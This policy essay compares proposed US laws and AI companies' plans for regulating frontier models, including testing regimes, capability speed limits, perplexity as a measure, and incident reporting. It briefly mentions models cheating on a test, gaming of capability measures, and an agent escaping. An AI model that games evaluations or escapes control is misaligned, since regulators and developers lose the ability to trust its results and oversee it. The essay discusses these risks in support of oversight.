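Members of Congress have put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise the testing of advanced models, the government could block dangerous ones, and states could keep their own stronger laws. The table follows Hashim, Irwin and Ford's comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

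| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must happen before release? | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |
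| Can the government limit the pace of development? | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with what is new about frontier models. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally. Developers would be liable if a model took unintended actions against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee the work. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

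The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, developers would not have to follow most of it until September 2028.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Public Citizen and other non-profits are also asking a California court to halt development.

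Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to pass a law they would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the new Congress as a chance for light rules that address the main concerns. The vice president said in September that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A strict federal law in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, though another serious incident could change that.

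### The companies' own plans

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in November, he also outlined a law for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the overall pace of AI development. Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day version of this wait, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

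Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued instead for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This resembles Karnofsky's if-then commitments, except that the thresholds would apply across the industry. The limits would also be "evolving", which the education researcher Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, took to mean that there would be no limits.

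The limits need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it has not seen and records the probability *p* it assigns to each correct next word or part of a word. With *N* such probabilities, perplexity is 1 divided by the *N*th root of *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

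Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Such training can make a model far better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while building the kind of model it was meant to prevent.

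### Lessons from the earlier cases

**Promises should be measurable, and outsiders should check them.** Outsiders could quickly show who had broken the Seoul promise and Germany's agreement on hate speech, because both were specific enough to check. The accord's December deadlines improve on the vague White House commitments of 2023, since outsiders can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But a company could hire an auditor and learn nothing useful, so it would be better to promise that the auditor will run named tests by a fixed date and publish the results.

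Outside checks are only as reliable as the tests they use, and AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Models can cheat on a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and developers may behave better when they expect an inspection, as platforms seem to have done. Permanent access for evaluators would help. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but it could end the arrangement.

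**Voluntary codes should have a date on which the law takes over.** Platforms accepted stricter reporting on disinformation once the Digital Services Act was close, and X was still fined under the act after leaving the disinformation code. A developer that left the White House accord would face no comparable federal law.

A date can also backfire, as it did when platforms cut their commitments just before the disinformation code became a benchmark. Lawmakers could prevent this by basing the minimum on the commitments companies had in place on an earlier date, such as the day a bill was introduced. They would need to apply the same minimum to every large developer to avoid punishing the companies that had promised most. This would work only if companies believed the law was coming, and a possible veto makes that harder to believe.

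**Regulators should have the power to issue orders.** Watchlists kept growing after the UK Information Commissioner's Office published its opinion on live facial recognition, whereas an order from Italy's data protection authority soon led OpenAI to change its safeguards. Of the American proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to granting this power, through its emergency orders.

Such orders work best on a company that wants something the regulator controls. OpenAI did in Italy, but 4chan does not in Britain. The largest American developers can hardly give up their home market, so a federal order should work well against them, but much less well against a foreign developer that had already published its weights. The unpublished American testing framework shows why the law should state when officials may issue an order and let a court review that order.

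**Limiting scale until rules arrive** is the lesson with the weakest evidence, because nobody has tested it properly. A temporary limit on live facial recognition could have kept lawmakers' options open before ministers had vans and arrest figures to defend. Scotland's police went without the technology, but even that wasn't a proper test, because they could watch English forces try it.

Scale is also harder to define for a model than for a camera. Lawmakers could limit the number of users, the computing power a developer uses for training, or the amount of research it hands over to AI. Amodei's speed limit deals with the last, which matters most if models start to improve their successors with little human help. The limit should expire when permanent rules begin, so that it doesn't become an excuse for not writing them.

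**Lawmakers should require incident reports early.** They can write reporting rules without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and the reports give them facts for writing the other rules. The lack of reporting rules has already caused problems. In Britain, the ICO complained that nobody had told it about bias in the police's facial recognition database. In the United States, Anthropic disclosed a visa application from May only in October. The EU's code gives developers at most 15 days to report any serious incident after they learn of it, though Anthropic may have discovered the application late.

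A company may keep quiet about an incident if reporting it could lead to a lawsuit. The American task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such limits could encourage honesty if they protect only companies that report promptly and leave victims free to sue. Companies also need to risk a penalty if they stay silent. The EU can fine a developer for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request, as Cornelißen notes, but the task force has announced no penalty.

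**A regulator needs staff before its powers begin.** The EU's AI Office had a year to prepare for enforcement but began enforcing with a very small evaluation unit, as Stan reported. National governments were further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, as 高 reported.

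This doesn't prove that a larger staff would have prevented any particular failure. OpenAI had a duty to report the RubyGems incident however many people the AI Office employed. A small regulator can also borrow expertise. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the lesson applies directly to the SAFE AI Act, which would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, while most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months. Congress would need to pay for evaluators from the start. Otherwise, the secretary would have too few people able to judge a model when deciding whether to halt it.

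### Capture, poor measures and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture happens when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The risk is real because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and its own speed limit, so a law requiring both would be easier for it to comply with than for a competitor.

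Companies have even more control over voluntary promises than over a statute. The White House accord, which Sacks welcomed as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", lets each company hire its own auditor. The risk of capture is a good reason to have a regulator choose the auditors and the tests.

Compulsory incident reports, powers to issue orders and a well-staffed regulator withstand this objection best. They can apply most strictly to the largest developers, and a regulator with its own experts relies less on companies' advice. A legal backstop withstands the objection if lawmakers add to the companies' promises instead of copying them. Limits on scale are more vulnerable, because a cap at today's level could keep today's leaders ahead.

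Another objection is that early rules may write a poor measure into law, much as the EU's hate speech code kept a target that companies could still meet as their reviews slowed. Perplexity could fail as a measure sooner, since developers would have an incentive to improve everything it doesn't measure. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar problem if, as Reason argues, its definitions already cover systems in ordinary use.

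This objection weakens capability limits most, and measurable promises to some extent. Lawmakers could put the measures in a code that a regulator can revise, but if the regulator is as slow as Ofcom was over intimate images, a developer may release several models before the code changes. An expiry date on each measure would at least force someone to reconsider it. Incident reports, powers to issue orders and adequate staffing don't depend on a single measure of ability, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

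Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer, because American lawmakers can't bind Chinese developers in China. Amodei himself argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Parekh writes that Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

How much a limit would endanger the American lead depends on the size of that lead. A 90-day wait would at most halve a six-month lead, but it could eliminate a two-month one. A long or repeated delay therefore requires an agreement with China or a large lead, and even then a developer elsewhere could publish its model's weights. The case for short delays is stronger, particularly if developers use the time to protect their models from theft, which would give away the lead even without a delay.

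The other lessons take little time to apply. Developers can report incidents, let auditors in and answer a regulator's questions while they keep building models. The EU has already sent binding requests to several Chinese companies. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Both governments have an interest in finding out quickly if an agent escapes, whichever country it came from.
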